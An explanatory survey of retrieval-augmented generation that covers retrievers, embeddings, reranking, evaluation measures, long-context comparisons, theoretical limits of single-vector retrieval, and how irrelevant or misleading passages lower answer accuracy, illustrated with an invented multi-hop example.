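# Retrieval-augmented generation: redundant and irrelevant passages, knowledge graphs, and retrieval agents

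## How retrieval-augmented generation works

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program fetches material from an outside source and places it in a language model's prompt before the model answers a question. The source may be an encyclopedia, a company's files, a set of manuals or the web. A component called the retriever ranks pieces of text for the question, and the language model, called the reader, receives the best-ranked pieces and writes the answer.

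The technique dates from May 2020, when *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) attached a searchable index of Wikipedia to a text-generating model. Earlier systems had combined retrieval with language models, but mainly to copy answers out of documents. *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Brown, Roman and Devereux, 2025) reviewed 128 highly cited studies published up to May 2025 and treated the 2020 design as the standard baseline.

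### Why a model needs outside sources

A language model's knowledge is stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and does not grow after training ends. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives obvious examples of what the model lacks, such as a client's files, a product catalogue or yesterday's news. Further training on the missing material is often impossible because many commercial models do not expose their parameters. Where it is possible, the cost rises with the amount of data, and the model may get worse at things it could do before. When a model lacks a fact, it may give a fluent but invented answer, and even when it is right, it cannot point to a passage that supports the answer. The main promise of RAG is grounding, which means basing an answer on retrieved evidence that supports it.

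Lewis and colleagues' retrieval system matched the reference answer exactly on 44.5% of questions in Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with short answers. Two versions of a model with 11 billion parameters scored 34.5% and 36.6% without retrieval, while the retrieval system's generator had 400 million parameters. Replacing the index with a newer one also updated the system's answers without retraining. Two years later, *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) tested ten language models on PopQA, a set of questions about entities that include many obscure ones, and found that a single retrieved paragraph significantly improved the smaller models' performance.

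Those models are now several generations old, and newer ones have memorized far more of Wikipedia. This is a bigger problem for the tests than for the case for retrieval. Tang and colleagues point out that the most common benchmarks still use public text older than the models being tested, so part of every score reflects what the model memorized in training. Those benchmarks contain few private or recent documents, where retrieval has the most to offer.

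### From documents to an answer

This example follows the standard pipeline using a corpus of five invented passages and the question "In which city was the founder of Arden Optics born?"

- P1: "Mira Holt has founded Arden Optics, a new lens maker."
- P2: "Mira Holt founds Arden Optics, a new maker of lenses."
- P3: "Mira Holt was born in Tromsø."
- P4: "Arden Optics has opened an office in Bergen."
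- P5: "Jon Holt, brother of Arden's Mira Holt, was born in Oslo."

The answer is Tromsø, which a person can find in seconds by combining P1 and P3. Questions that require chaining two or more facts are called multi-hop questions.

The first step is to split documents into passages, also called chunks, which the system indexes and fetches as units. Lewis and colleagues split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) split 609 news articles into 6,296 windows of 256 tokens. (A token is the unit in which models read text, roughly three quarters of an English word.) Splitting text into fixed windows is fast and predictable, but a window can end partway through an idea, and a passage separated from its document loses the title, author and date that might have identified it. Some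 systems therefore let a language model choose the boundaries, or run the whole document through the encoder before dividing it, which takes extra computation for every document.

Next, an encoder model turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers placed so that texts with similar content lie close together. The system does this once, before any question arrives, and stores the results in an index. When a question comes in, the encoder embeds it too, and the retriever compares the two lists. The usual comparison is cosine similarity. For a question embedding *q* and a passage embedding *p*, each with *n* numbers,

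$$\cos(q,p)=\frac{q\cdot p}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i p_i}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i^2}}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. The denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths, and dividing by it ensures that only their directions affect the similarity. For example, for the two-number embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the numerator is 24, both lengths are 5, and the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The similarity ranges from −1 to 1. The 2020 system used only the numerator, called the inner product, which gives the same ranking when all embeddings have the same length.

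The retriever then returns the *k* passages with the highest scores, a step called top-*k* search. Comparing a question with 21 million embeddings one at a time would be slow, so large systems use approximate indexes. These examine only a promising part of the collection and may occasionally miss a close match.

For the Arden Optics question, suppose the similarities come out as follows. The numbers are illustrative, but the pattern is common.

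| Rank | Passage | Similarity | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P1 | 0.86 | Mira Holt is the founder |
| 2 | P2 | 0.85 | The same fact again |
| 3 | P4 | 0.80 | A city, Bergen, that is not the answer |
| 4 | P5 | 0.74 | Another wrong city, Oslo |
| 5 | P3 | 0.62 | The answer, Tromsø |

With *k* = 3, the reader gets one fact twice, a misleading city, and no answer. P3 ranks last because it doesn't mention Arden Optics and the question doesn't mention Mira Holt. A system has reason to look for P3 only after it has read P1. Raising *k* to 4 makes the results worse by adding Oslo, and Tromsø appears only when the search returns the entire corpus.

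Banerjee and colleagues found the same pattern in their news articles, using questions that need two to four facts from different articles. The ten best passages contained at least one needed fact for 82% of questions and all the needed facts for 19%.

Systems can also search by keyword instead of by embedding. Keyword retrieval scores a passage by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight; the standard formula is BM25. It misses paraphrases but handles names, product codes and identifiers well. Hybrid systems run both searches and merge the rankings. Although it is the older method, keyword retrieval can outperform embeddings. On a simulated company archive of 511,959 documents, *BM25 Wins at Scale* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an answer score of 50.5 with BM25 and 29.9 with embeddings, using the same reader and the same passages.

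Many pipelines add a reranker, a second, slower model that reorders the retriever's best candidates. An embedding model encodes the question and passage separately, which makes search fast but means that neither text can affect how the other is encoded. A typical reranker processes both together and so compares them more closely, which is practical for a few dozen candidates but not for millions. However, a reranker cannot recover passages that the first search missed. If the retriever returns only P1, P2 and P4, reordering them will not produce Tromsø. Even with all five passages as candidates, a reranker that scores each one against the question alone is unlikely to move P3 up.

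In the last two steps, the program builds a prompt from an instruction, the selected passages and the question, and the reader writes its answer. The instruction can tell the reader to use only the supplied text, to cite the lines it relied on, and to decline when the text does not contain the answer. Given P1, P2 and P4, the reader should decline, but it may wrongly answer "Bergen" or give the right answer from its parameters. Lewis and colleagues found that their system answered 11.8% of Natural Questions items correctly when no retrieved passage contained the answer, so a correct answer does not prove that retrieval worked.

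In one respect the 2020 design differs from what most systems do now. It joined the question to one passage at a time, computed how probable each answer was given that passage, and added up the results, weighting each by the retriever's probability for the passage:

$$p(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{top-}k} p(z\mid x)\;p(y\mid x,z)$$

Here *x* is the question, *z* a passage and *y* the answer. Training adjusted the question encoder and the generator together, without labels for the correct passage. Under this formula the generator never receives P1 and P3 together, so it cannot chain them by reading. Current systems usually put all the selected passages into a single prompt, which allows chaining but also exposes the generator to every misleading passage at once.

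In the process described so far, the designer fixes the steps before the question arrives. Such a system is called a heuristic pipeline. A retrieval agent is instead a model that decides at each step whether to search, where to search, and what query to use. The stored material can also be a knowledge graph, which is a collection of facts called triples. Each triple consists of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, such as (Mira Holt, born in, Tromsø). The entities are the graph's nodes and the named relations are its edges, so a search can move from Arden Optics to Mira Holt and from her to Tromsø.

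### Questions that come with an image

A user might photograph a shop sign with the Arden Optics logo and ask where the company's founder was born. The question doesn't name the company, so a search on its text alone would return mostly irrelevant passages. The system has to use the photograph in the search too. It can have a model describe the photograph in words, or use an encoder that places images and text in a shared space, where cosine similarity can compare the photograph with passages directly. The rest of the pipeline is the same, except that the reader is a multimodal model, which takes images or other media as well as text, and the retrieved material may include pictures.

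### How researchers score retrieval and answers

A retriever can be measured by its recall, the share of all relevant passages that it returns, and its precision, the share of returned passages that are relevant. In the example, P1, P2 and P3 are all relevant, and the top three results include P1 and P2, so precision and recall are both 2/3. These scores are fairly high even though the results don't contain enough to answer the question, because P2 counts as a second success although it adds nothing to P1. Counting facts instead of passages gives a recall of 1/2, because the search found the founder but not her birthplace.

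For short answers the traditional measure is exact match, which gives 1 if the answer is identical to a reference answer and 0 otherwise, usually after removing capitals, punctuation and articles. Token F1 gives partial credit. It takes the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference (precision, *P*) and the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer (recall, *R*), and combines them:

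$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Both measures compare wording, so they can mislead. If the reference is "Tromsø, Norway", the wrong answer "Oslo, Norway" has *P* = *R* = 1/2 and an F1 of 0.50. The correct sentence "She was born in the city of Tromsø" shares one of its seven words (not counting "the") with the reference and has an F1 of only 0.22. Both answers score zero on exact match.

Many recent studies therefore use a second language model to judge whether an answer agrees with the reference, but this method can also fail. In *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy*, Hamilton, Singh and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 Pro as a judge and found that it marked some justified refusals as errors. In those cases, the reference was written as if the documents contained the answer, but they did not.

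### Why retrieval survives very long prompts

When Lewis and colleagues built their system, a model could process a few pages at a time. Context windows, the most text a model can process at once, are now much larger. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) lists windows from 200,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4.5 to 1.05 million for GPT 5.6 Sol. *War and Peace* is about 753,000 tokens. For a small collection, one could skip the retriever and paste the whole collection into the prompt.

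In one of the first large comparisons, by researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Michigan, *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* (2024) found that models of the Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4 generation did better on average with the full text than with retrieved passages, though retrieval cost much less. *LaRA* (2025) tested eleven models on 2,326 cases and found that the better choice depended on the model, the length of the text, the task and the quality of the retrieval.

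In June 2026, Hamilton and colleagues published a comparison of one-shot retrieval with supplying whole documents. They asked GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano, in the versions of 17 March 2026, 162 questions about three factory machines. The prompts contained either the manuals for all three machines, about 248,000 tokens, or passages found by embedding search, about 8,400 tokens. Across both models, 73.1% of answers were correct with the full manuals and 65.4% with retrieval, a statistically significant difference. The full manuals cost 26 times as much per question, an average of 11.8 cents against 0.45 cents. Retrieval has other expenses, but they are small; embedding text cost 2 cents per million tokens.

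That ratio depends on how the provider bills. The manuals came in the same order every time, and providers often discount text that they have recently processed. Belcak and colleagues quote list prices that charge a tenth of the normal rate for such cached input. If the same discount applied to every manual prompt after the first, the ratio in the safety test would fall from 26 to a little under 3. An organisation that asks many questions of one stable set of manuals might well pay the difference to get eight more correct answers in a hundred.

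The evidence on speed is mixed. In the safety test, using the full manuals was no slower than retrieval. The median response times were 2.8 seconds with the full manuals and 4.0 seconds with retrieval, and the averages did not differ significantly. *HeadMem* (2026) ran the small open model Llama-3.1-8B on its own hardware, where eight questions about a 128,000-token text took 21.7 seconds with the full text and 1.95 seconds with embedding search, even though the model processed the full text only once. The safety test used a commercial service, whose overhead probably hid the difference.

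Whole documents also keep information that splitting destroys. Banerjee and colleagues tested five leading models on sets of eleven research papers. Each question was about one paper, identified only by an author's surname or a few words of its title. Every model scored higher when it read all eleven papers than it did with the best retrieval variant, by 0.05 to 0.13 on a judge's scale from 0 to 1. The comparison used only 38 questions, so the size of this advantage is less certain than its direction.

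All these results compare giving a model the full text with a single search. In November 2026, Belcak and colleagues instead compared the full text with giving a model the documents as files and letting it search them by keyword, reading a short stretch at a time and condensing its notes when they grow too long. On LOONG, a set of 1,600 questions about financial reports, legal cases and academic papers, GPT 5.6 Sol scored 79.3 with everything in the prompt and 84.6 when it read selectively. At the list prices of 29 September 2026, the cost of running the whole set fell from $1,090 to $253. The differences were smaller on LongBench v2, a set of 503 multiple-choice questions on long texts. Selective reading raised GPT 5.6 Sol's score from 70.8% to 72.6% and its cost from $79 to $90, while Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 68.0% to 67.6%. The paper also reports far larger savings, but these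 are based on a model of what short prompts ought to cost, not on prices that anyone charges.

So the full text's lead in the safety test may be due more to one-shot search than to retrieval itself, though the two studies also differ in their models and documents. A model that can search again after reading P1 can look up Mira Holt by name.

The comparison no longer applies once a collection is too large to fit in the context window. The company archive that Wang and colleagues used holds 601 million tokens, more than 500 times the largest window mentioned above. Their one-shot pipelines read only about 5,000 to 6,000 tokens per question, and this hardly changed as the archive grew from 1,144 documents to its full size. Accuracy fell over the same range, even though the questions and relevant documents stayed the same. BM25's score dropped from 74.7 to 50.5, and embedding search's score dropped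 from 58.1 to 29.9.

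## What makes a passage relevant, and how retrieval misses it

The precision and recall scores for the Arden Optics question are based on counting P1, P2 and P3 as relevant. But researchers use "relevant" in at least four senses, and a different set of the five passages is relevant under each.

A passage can be relevant by being on the topic, which is roughly what a similarity score estimates. P1, P2 and P4 are clearly on the topic, but P3 is only recognizable as such to someone who already knows who Mira Holt is.

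A passage can also contain the answer, as only P3 does. Many tests check for this by searching for the answer as a string of characters, which takes little computation but is unreliable. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Muthyam (2026) points out that short answers such as "South" or "5,000" turn up in many unrelated passages.

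In a third sense, a passage is relevant if adding it to the prompt makes a correct answer more likely. This depends on the model and on the rest of the prompt. P1 helps a model that has never come across the company, but not one that learned the founder's name in training.

Finally, a set of passages is sufficient if together they settle the question. P3 is not sufficient alone, because it doesn't connect Mira Holt to the company. P5 almost supplies the connection by calling her "Arden's Mira Holt", but that could describe an employee. A sufficient set needs P3 and either P1 or P2.

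| Passage | On the topic | Contains the answer | Useful to a reader that knows none of these facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Yes | No | Yes, with P3 |
| P2 | Yes | No | Only if P1 is missing |
| P3 | Barely | Yes | Yes, with P1 or P2 |
| P4 | Yes | No | No |
| P5 | Partly | No | No |

Five of the ten possible three-passage prompts are sufficient, but the retriever's top three passages do not form one of them. The standard retriever scores each passage separately, mostly for topic, while the reader needs a set of passages that are sufficient together.

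### Sufficient context

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines sufficiency in a way that a program can apply. Retrieved text *C* is sufficient for a question *Q* if and only if some answer *A′* is a plausible answer to *Q* given the information in *C*. "Plausible" means that the answer is of the right kind, so the answer to a question about a birthplace must be a place.

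The definition doesn't refer to the correct answer, so a system can apply it to live questions. For the same reason, a sufficient context can be wrong. If the prompt held P1 and a passage that wrongly gives Mira Holt's birthplace as Bodø, the context would be sufficient for a false answer. Adding P3 would make it insufficient, because the passages would contradict each other.

For multi-hop questions, the reader is allowed to combine facts in the text but not to supply a fact the text leaves out. In Joren and colleagues' example, a text that gives only the birthplace of Bob's mother does not establish where Bob was born. The text would be sufficient if it also said that all her children were born in New York. By this standard, P3 and P5 together are insufficient.

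To test whether a model could apply the definition, the researchers labelled 115 pairs of questions and contexts by hand, including many contexts that were closely related to the question but insufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched 93% of the labels. Checking only whether the reference answer appeared in the context matched 81%, but this method requires knowing the answer in advance.

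The researchers then used Gemini to sort the contexts in three question sets into sufficient and insufficient. In MuSiQue, a set of multi-hop questions that comes with its own passages, Gemini labeled 55.4% of the contexts insufficient. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. They attribute most of these correct answers to knowledge from training. In other cases, the model guessed correctly between two options or filled in a missing fact itself.

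Retrieval also made the models decline less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Declining whenever the context is insufficient would lose many correct answers, so Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence estimate and declined when the combination predicted an error. Among the questions answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2% to 10%. Current models will have different rates, but the definition of sufficient context applies equally well to them.

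### Needed passages that don't resemble the question

P3 ranked last because it doesn't resemble the question, and only P1 shows why P3 matters. A better embedding model would not help much. It might encode that P3 is about a birthplace, but that wouldn't distinguish it from P5, which is also about a birthplace.

Even a single-fact question can have this problem. *From Association to Causation* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of 471 company documents for how to assess the security of cross-border data transfers. The national guideline on exactly that subject came sixth. A commentary on data rules for the car industry ranked higher because it repeated the question's keywords, while the guideline used them mainly in its headings and described the procedure in other words.

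Their remedy removes the keywords a document shares with the question and scores the document by the words that remain. This moved the guideline into the top three. On a small test collection built to reproduce the problem, it improved the needed document's average rank from 2.88 to 1.25. But it did worse than ordinary similarity on three public benchmarks, so shared vocabulary is usually a sign of relevance and misleads only in some collections.

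How a user words a question matters for the same reason. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025), which draws on more than 1,092 experiments, found that small changes to a question can significantly worsen the results of common retrievers.

### What splitting removes

Sometimes a passage doesn't match the question even though the full document would have. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, describe a question about why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The passage with the answer explained that "the country" faces the part of the Pacific where most typhoons form. The country's name was in a different passage, so the retriever ranked the answer too low. In another case, the split fell just after the sentence naming a travel company's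 new booking platform. The system retrieved the text that followed, which praised "this user-friendly platform", and replied that the documents did not specify which platform.

Muthyam measured how often splitting text into passages destroys an answer, using 500 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Splitting into 80-token passages made 23 questions unanswerable before any search took place, compared with 3 for 140-token passages. Part of the loss came from a cleaning rule that discarded leftover pieces of 20 tokens or fewer.

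### What a single vector can represent

*Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) explains that when a whole passage is compressed into one embedding, a high similarity score may reflect general relatedness but not the one detail that decides whether the passage is relevant.

*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit that applies however well the model is trained. The proof assumes that every document and question is a vector of length 1 with *d* numbers, and that for every possible set of *k* documents, some question vector scores each document in the set at least 2γ higher than every document outside it.

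Take two question vectors that select different sets. One scores some document *i* at least 2γ above some document *j*, and the other does the reverse. Since two document vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, this is possible only if the question vectors are at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around all the question vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. Volume in *d* dimensions grows with the *d*-th power of the radius, which limits how many balls fit. With *n* documents there are $\binom{n}{k}$ sets, and so

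$$\binom{n}{k}\le\left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^{d},\qquad\text{hence}\qquad d\ge\frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}$$

For a million documents and a score gap of 0.2, the formula gives a minimum of 12 dimensions to handle all pairs and 52 to handle all sets of ten. Both are well below the several hundred to 4,096 dimensions that embeddings commonly have. But Weller and colleagues needed far more than the minimum when they adjusted the vectors directly to fit every pair, with no text involved. Extrapolating from small collections, they estimated that 1,024 dimensions could handle all pairs from about 4 million documents, and 4,096 dimensions all pairs from about 250 million.

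They then built LIMIT, a test with 50,000 short documents, each listing things a person likes. The 1,000 questions have the form "Who likes X?", and each has two correct documents. All the correct documents come from a group of 46, and the questions cover nearly every pair in that group. According to *Retrieval Faces Hard Limits*, a summary of the results, the best single-vector model found 19% of the correct documents in its top 100, and Gemini Embeddings found about 10%. BM25 found nearly 90%, but it had an advantage because the questions and documents used identical words. In a 46-document version, Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the documents with synonyms, and BM25's score fell by more than 89%, below the scores of most of the embedding models.

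The theorem is correct, but it probably does not explain these failures. Weller and colleagues fitted the 46-document version of LIMIT into 12 dimensions by adjusting the vectors freely, but real models with thousands of dimensions still failed on it. S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) note in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* that 2*k* + 1 dimensions are enough to retrieve every set of *k* documents if relevant documents can outscore the rest by any margin, however small. Five dimensions are therefore enough for LIMIT's pairs.

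Requiring a usable gap raises the number of dimensions needed less than one might expect. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, proved that a dimension proportional to *k* log *n* achieves nearly the largest gap possible. That largest gap shrinks as *k* grows. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *$\mathbb{R}^{2k}$ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-$k$ Retrieval*, put it at about 1/√*k* for a large collection. A gap of 0.2 for every combination is therefore impossible in any number of dimensions once the sets have more than 25 documents.

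Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, provide the most direct evidence on why retrieval misses relevant passages. They took existing document embeddings for 20 datasets and used the known correct documents to compute, for each question, a vector that ranked those documents as high as possible. On nearly all the datasets, these vectors found at least 95% of the correct documents. Real encoders, which are given only the question, rarely found more than 50% and often found less than 25%. The encoders failed to place questions near the right documents, even though the document embeddings made this possible.

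Additional training did not fix this. On BRIGHT, a benchmark whose questions often share few keywords with the documents that help answer them, a trained Qwen3 encoder found 98% of the correct documents for its training questions and 25% for new ones. Wikum and colleagues caution that other training methods might do better. Even so, training on other questions would not supply the fact needed for the Arden Optics question. A vector close to both P1 and P3 may well exist, but an encoder could produce it only with the information that Mira Holt founded the company, which is what the search is meant to find.

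One alternative is to keep an embedding for every token. A multi-vector retriever compares each question token *qᵢ* with every passage token *pⱼ*, keeps the best match for each, and adds up the results:

$$s(q,p)=\sum_i \max_j\; q_i\cdot p_j$$

This preserves details that a single vector can lose, but it requires a much larger index. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) constructs ranking tasks for which single vectors must be exponentially large while multi-vector embeddings stay manageable. In Wikum and colleagues' experiments, a trained multi-vector model found 99.8% of the correct documents for new LIMIT questions, compared with 6.8% for the trained Qwen3 encoder. The formula still scores passages by how well their tokens match the question, so the name Mira Holt does not raise P3's score.

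### Finding the stage that failed

A wrong answer does not show which step caused it. Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to sort out the causes in *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System*, drawing their list from three projects in research, education and biomedicine. They concluded that developers can validate a RAG system only once it is in operation.

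Leung and colleagues expanded the list to sixteen types of error across four stages of the pipeline. They ran a typical pipeline on 3,108 questions about finance, law and medicine, and a language model judged 832 answers wrong. A program then traced each error backwards. It attributed the error to the reader if the reader had received enough of the correct passages, and to the reranker if the reranker had dropped them. Otherwise, it checked whether the correct passages contained the question's main concepts, and attributed the error to retrieval if they did and to splitting if they did not.

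The researchers also labelled a sample of the errors by hand, assigning each to the earliest stage that went wrong. Their labels matched the program's in only 57.8% of cases.

| Stage | Types of error | Program's count | Program's count after repairs | Hand-labelled sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Passages too small, too large, or cut off from their context | 239 | 88 | 77 |
| Retrieval | Needed passages missing; results only loosely related or matching keywords alone | 262 | 130 | 161 |
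| Reranking | Needed passages dropped; irrelevant ones promoted | 59 | 28 | 46 |
| Answering | Eight types, including misreading, invention, bad arithmetic and failure to decline | 272 | 288 | 93 |
| Total | | 832 | 534 | 377 |

The hand labels are the better guide, and by those labels three quarters of the errors occurred before the reader started writing. Invented content, the failure that gets the most public attention, accounted for only 34 of the program's 832 cases. The proportions depend on the documents, however. The program found no splitting errors on a second dataset, whose editors had prepared self-contained passages. Benchmarks that supply ready-made passages can therefore hide splitting errors that a company will meet as soon as it loads its own files.

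The researchers split the text at sentence boundaries and passed more passages to the reader, and errors fell from 832 to 534. Because the researchers made both changes together, the separate effect of each is unknown. Answering errors rose slightly, perhaps because the reader now received the evidence for some questions and misread it.

### When more passages give worse answers

Muthyam tested the effect of retrieving more passages in a study of 56 runs, published in June 2026. In 32 of them he varied the passage size, the number of passages and the use of a reranker. The other 24 tested random corruption of the results and repeatability. The averages for the 32 runs were:

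| Passages retrieved | Source paragraph found | Answer present in prompt | Exact match | Average prompt length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.6% | 69.9% | 45.5% | 242 |
| 3 | 77.8% | 74.9% | 48.1% | 341 |
| 4 | 80.7% | 77.8% | 40.8% | 425 |
| 5 | 83.4% | 79.6% | 36.7% | 470 |

Each increase in the number of passages made the prompt more likely to contain the answer, but answers got worse after three passages. The drop was sharpest with 120-token passages. Going from three to five of these raised the share of prompts containing the answer from 76.6% to 81.8%, but exact match fell from 49.6% to 19.6%.

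Muthyam suggests that the extra text diluted the reader model's attention or that the program cut off long prompts. Truncation deserves more weight than he gives it. The reader was FLAN-T5-base, a small, old model, and the program limited its input to 512 tokens. The question came after the passages, so the longest prompts may have lost part of the question. With 140-token passages, exact match rose from 26.0% with four passages to 45.4% with five, which is hard to explain by distraction alone.

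The study shows that a better retrieval score can accompany much worse answers, so developers need to measure both, but it is weak evidence that current readers do best with three passages. *RAGGED* (Hsia, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) compared many combinations of retrievers and readers and found that some readers improve with more passages while others get worse, depending mainly on how well they tolerate irrelevant text.

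### What the common repairs fix

Contextual embeddings address the loss of context when a document is split into passages. The system adds the document's title or a short description to each passage before embedding it, or encodes the whole document before dividing it. The typhoon passage would then be linked to the Philippines. This would help P3 if it came from a page about Arden Optics, because the added context would link it to the question. If it came from a list of people born in Tromsø, the context would not connect it to the company.

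Query rewriting helps when the question and the relevant passage use different words. A model rephrases the question, adds related terms, or drafts a hypothetical answer to use as the search query. For the data-transfer question, a draft that described an assessment procedure might have matched the guideline's wording. Rewriting cannot supply the name Mira Holt unless the model already knows it or has read P1, and if it has read P1, the system is doing a second search.

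How much reranking helps depends on whether the reranker uses information that the retriever didn't. Muthyam's reranker had little measurable effect because it used almost the same similarity measure as the retriever. On Liu and colleagues' test collection, a trained reranker improved the needed document's average rank only from 2.88 to 2.63.

A model that reads all the candidates at once can find relevant passages that an embedding model misses. Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the 46 documents of the small LIMIT test and all 1,000 questions in a single prompt, and it answered them all correctly. The best embedding model ranked fewer than 60% of the correct documents in its top two. If the retriever returned all five Arden Optics passages, a model like Gemini could read the founder's name in P1 and use it to select P3.

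## Irrelevant passages that mislead the model

In the Arden Optics example, P4 may lead the reader to answer "Bergen" because the question asks for a city and P4 names one. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to measure how strongly a single passage leads a model to answer.

### Measuring distraction

The test prompt contains a question, one irrelevant passage, and an instruction to answer from the passage or output "NO-RESPONSE" if the answer isn't there. For a question *q* and a passage *p*, the distracting effect is the probability that the model does not decline:

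$$\mathrm{DE}_q(p)=1-P(\text{NO-RESPONSE}\mid q,p)$$

If a model given only P4 declines to answer with probability 0.3, the distracting effect of P4 on that model is 0.7. The test takes little compute because a program can read this probability from the model without generating an answer. Testing each passage alone also separates its effect from that of the other passages in a normal prompt.

A high score does not always mean that the passage misled the model. A model that already knows where Mira Holt was born might ignore the instruction and answer "Tromsø", and the measure would count this correct answer as distraction. Amiraz and colleagues argue that such a habit would affect all passages for a question similarly, so they use the scores mainly to rank passages for the same question. That is reasonable, but they also apply fixed cut-offs across questions, calling passages above 0.8 "hard"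 distractors and those below 0.2 "weak".

The measure also works best for questions that a single passage can answer. Amiraz and colleagues treat a passage as irrelevant if it neither contains nor implies the answer. By that rule P1 is irrelevant, although the reader needs it to identify the founder.

### Which passages distract most

The researchers tested seven open models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters on 4,700 questions from Natural Questions, PopQA, TriviaQA and WebQA. They took some distractors from a search of Wikipedia and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write others, of four kinds:

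| Kind | What the passage does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Related topic | Gives facts about something close to the subject | For a question about Abraham Lincoln's birth, it gives his son Robert's birth date |
| Hypothetical | Describes a setting in which the answer would be different | For a question about fifth-anniversary gifts, it says that Roman couples went hunting for a week |
| Negation | Mentions a wrong answer in order to deny it | It calls it a misconception that students pay no tax on earnings |
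| Modal statement | Offers a wrong answer as a possibility | It says that the Pyramids may have been built with a sloping embankment |

Of these, modal statements were the most distracting on average and related-topic passages the least. Real search results were often more distracting than either. The highest-ranked irrelevant passage after reranking was the most distracting more often than the passage from any other method, but for about 48% of questions another method produced a more distracting one.

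The researchers also tried to find distractors by subtracting the answer's embedding from the question's embedding and searching with the result. This should find passages that are on topic but far from the answer. The passages it found were less distracting than ordinary search results.

Irrelevant passages that a retriever ranked higher were more distracting, and reranking increased the average distracting effect in the top five positions. An irrelevant passage ranks high because it resembles a passage that answers the question, and this resemblance can also mislead the model. A reranker filters out the obviously irrelevant passages, so the ones that remain are more convincing.

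Reranking can still help because it also moves up relevant passages, which these averages leave out. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025), reranking BM25's results raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B from 51.2% to 59.3%. With a strong embedding retriever, reranking raised it only from 68.0% to 68.5%.

The seven models tended to rank passages in a similar order of distracting effect, and Amiraz and colleagues conclude that the effect is largely a property of the passage. That may be true of the order, but the size of the effect can differ greatly between models. One passage wrongly linked the song "On the Road Again" to the film *Smokey and the Bandit II* while calling the link a popular misconception. Its distracting effect was 1.00 for Falcon-3-3B and 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B.

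### When the correct passage is also there

A prompt normally contains several passages, and a distractor can lower accuracy even when the correct passage is among them. On Natural Questions, adding one hard distractor to the correct passage lowered accuracy by 5.9 to 11.5 points, depending on the model, while a weak distractor lowered it by 0.5 to 5.4 points. Hard distractors affected Llama-3.3-70B the least, reducing its accuracy from 81.1% to 75.2%, while all three 3-billion-parameter models lost more than 11 points. In one example, Falcon-3-3B was given the correct passage, which said that "On the Road Again" was written for the film *Honeysuckle Rose*, followed by the distractor about the misconception, and it answered "Smokey and the Bandit II".

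*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) controls for answers from memory by using only questions that a model had answered correctly without any passages. If the model switches to a wrong answer after seeing a passage, the passage is the likely cause. The paper tested six open models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions.

Some of the misleading passages were true but concerned the wrong year, place or entity. P5 is similar because it correctly gives the birthplace of the wrong Holt. For each true passage, the researchers wrote a false one that supported the same wrong answer but claimed to be about the right year, place or entity. A false version of P5 would say that Mira Holt was born in Oslo. The table gives the share of answers that switched to the wrong answer supported by the passage.

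| Passages in the prompt | True, but about the wrong case | False, about the right case |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading passage alone | 29.3% | 75.4% |
| Correct passage, then misleading passage | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| Misleading passage, then correct passage | 1.4% | 38.1% |

OLMo-2-13B raises the first figure considerably. It switched answers on 72.8% of questions when it saw only the true passage, while the other five models averaged 20.6%. The kind of mismatch also mattered. Passages about a different entity with the same name misled the models on 73.6% of questions, compared with 7.6% for one set of passages about the wrong location. These passages came from different datasets, so their wording may account for part of the difference.

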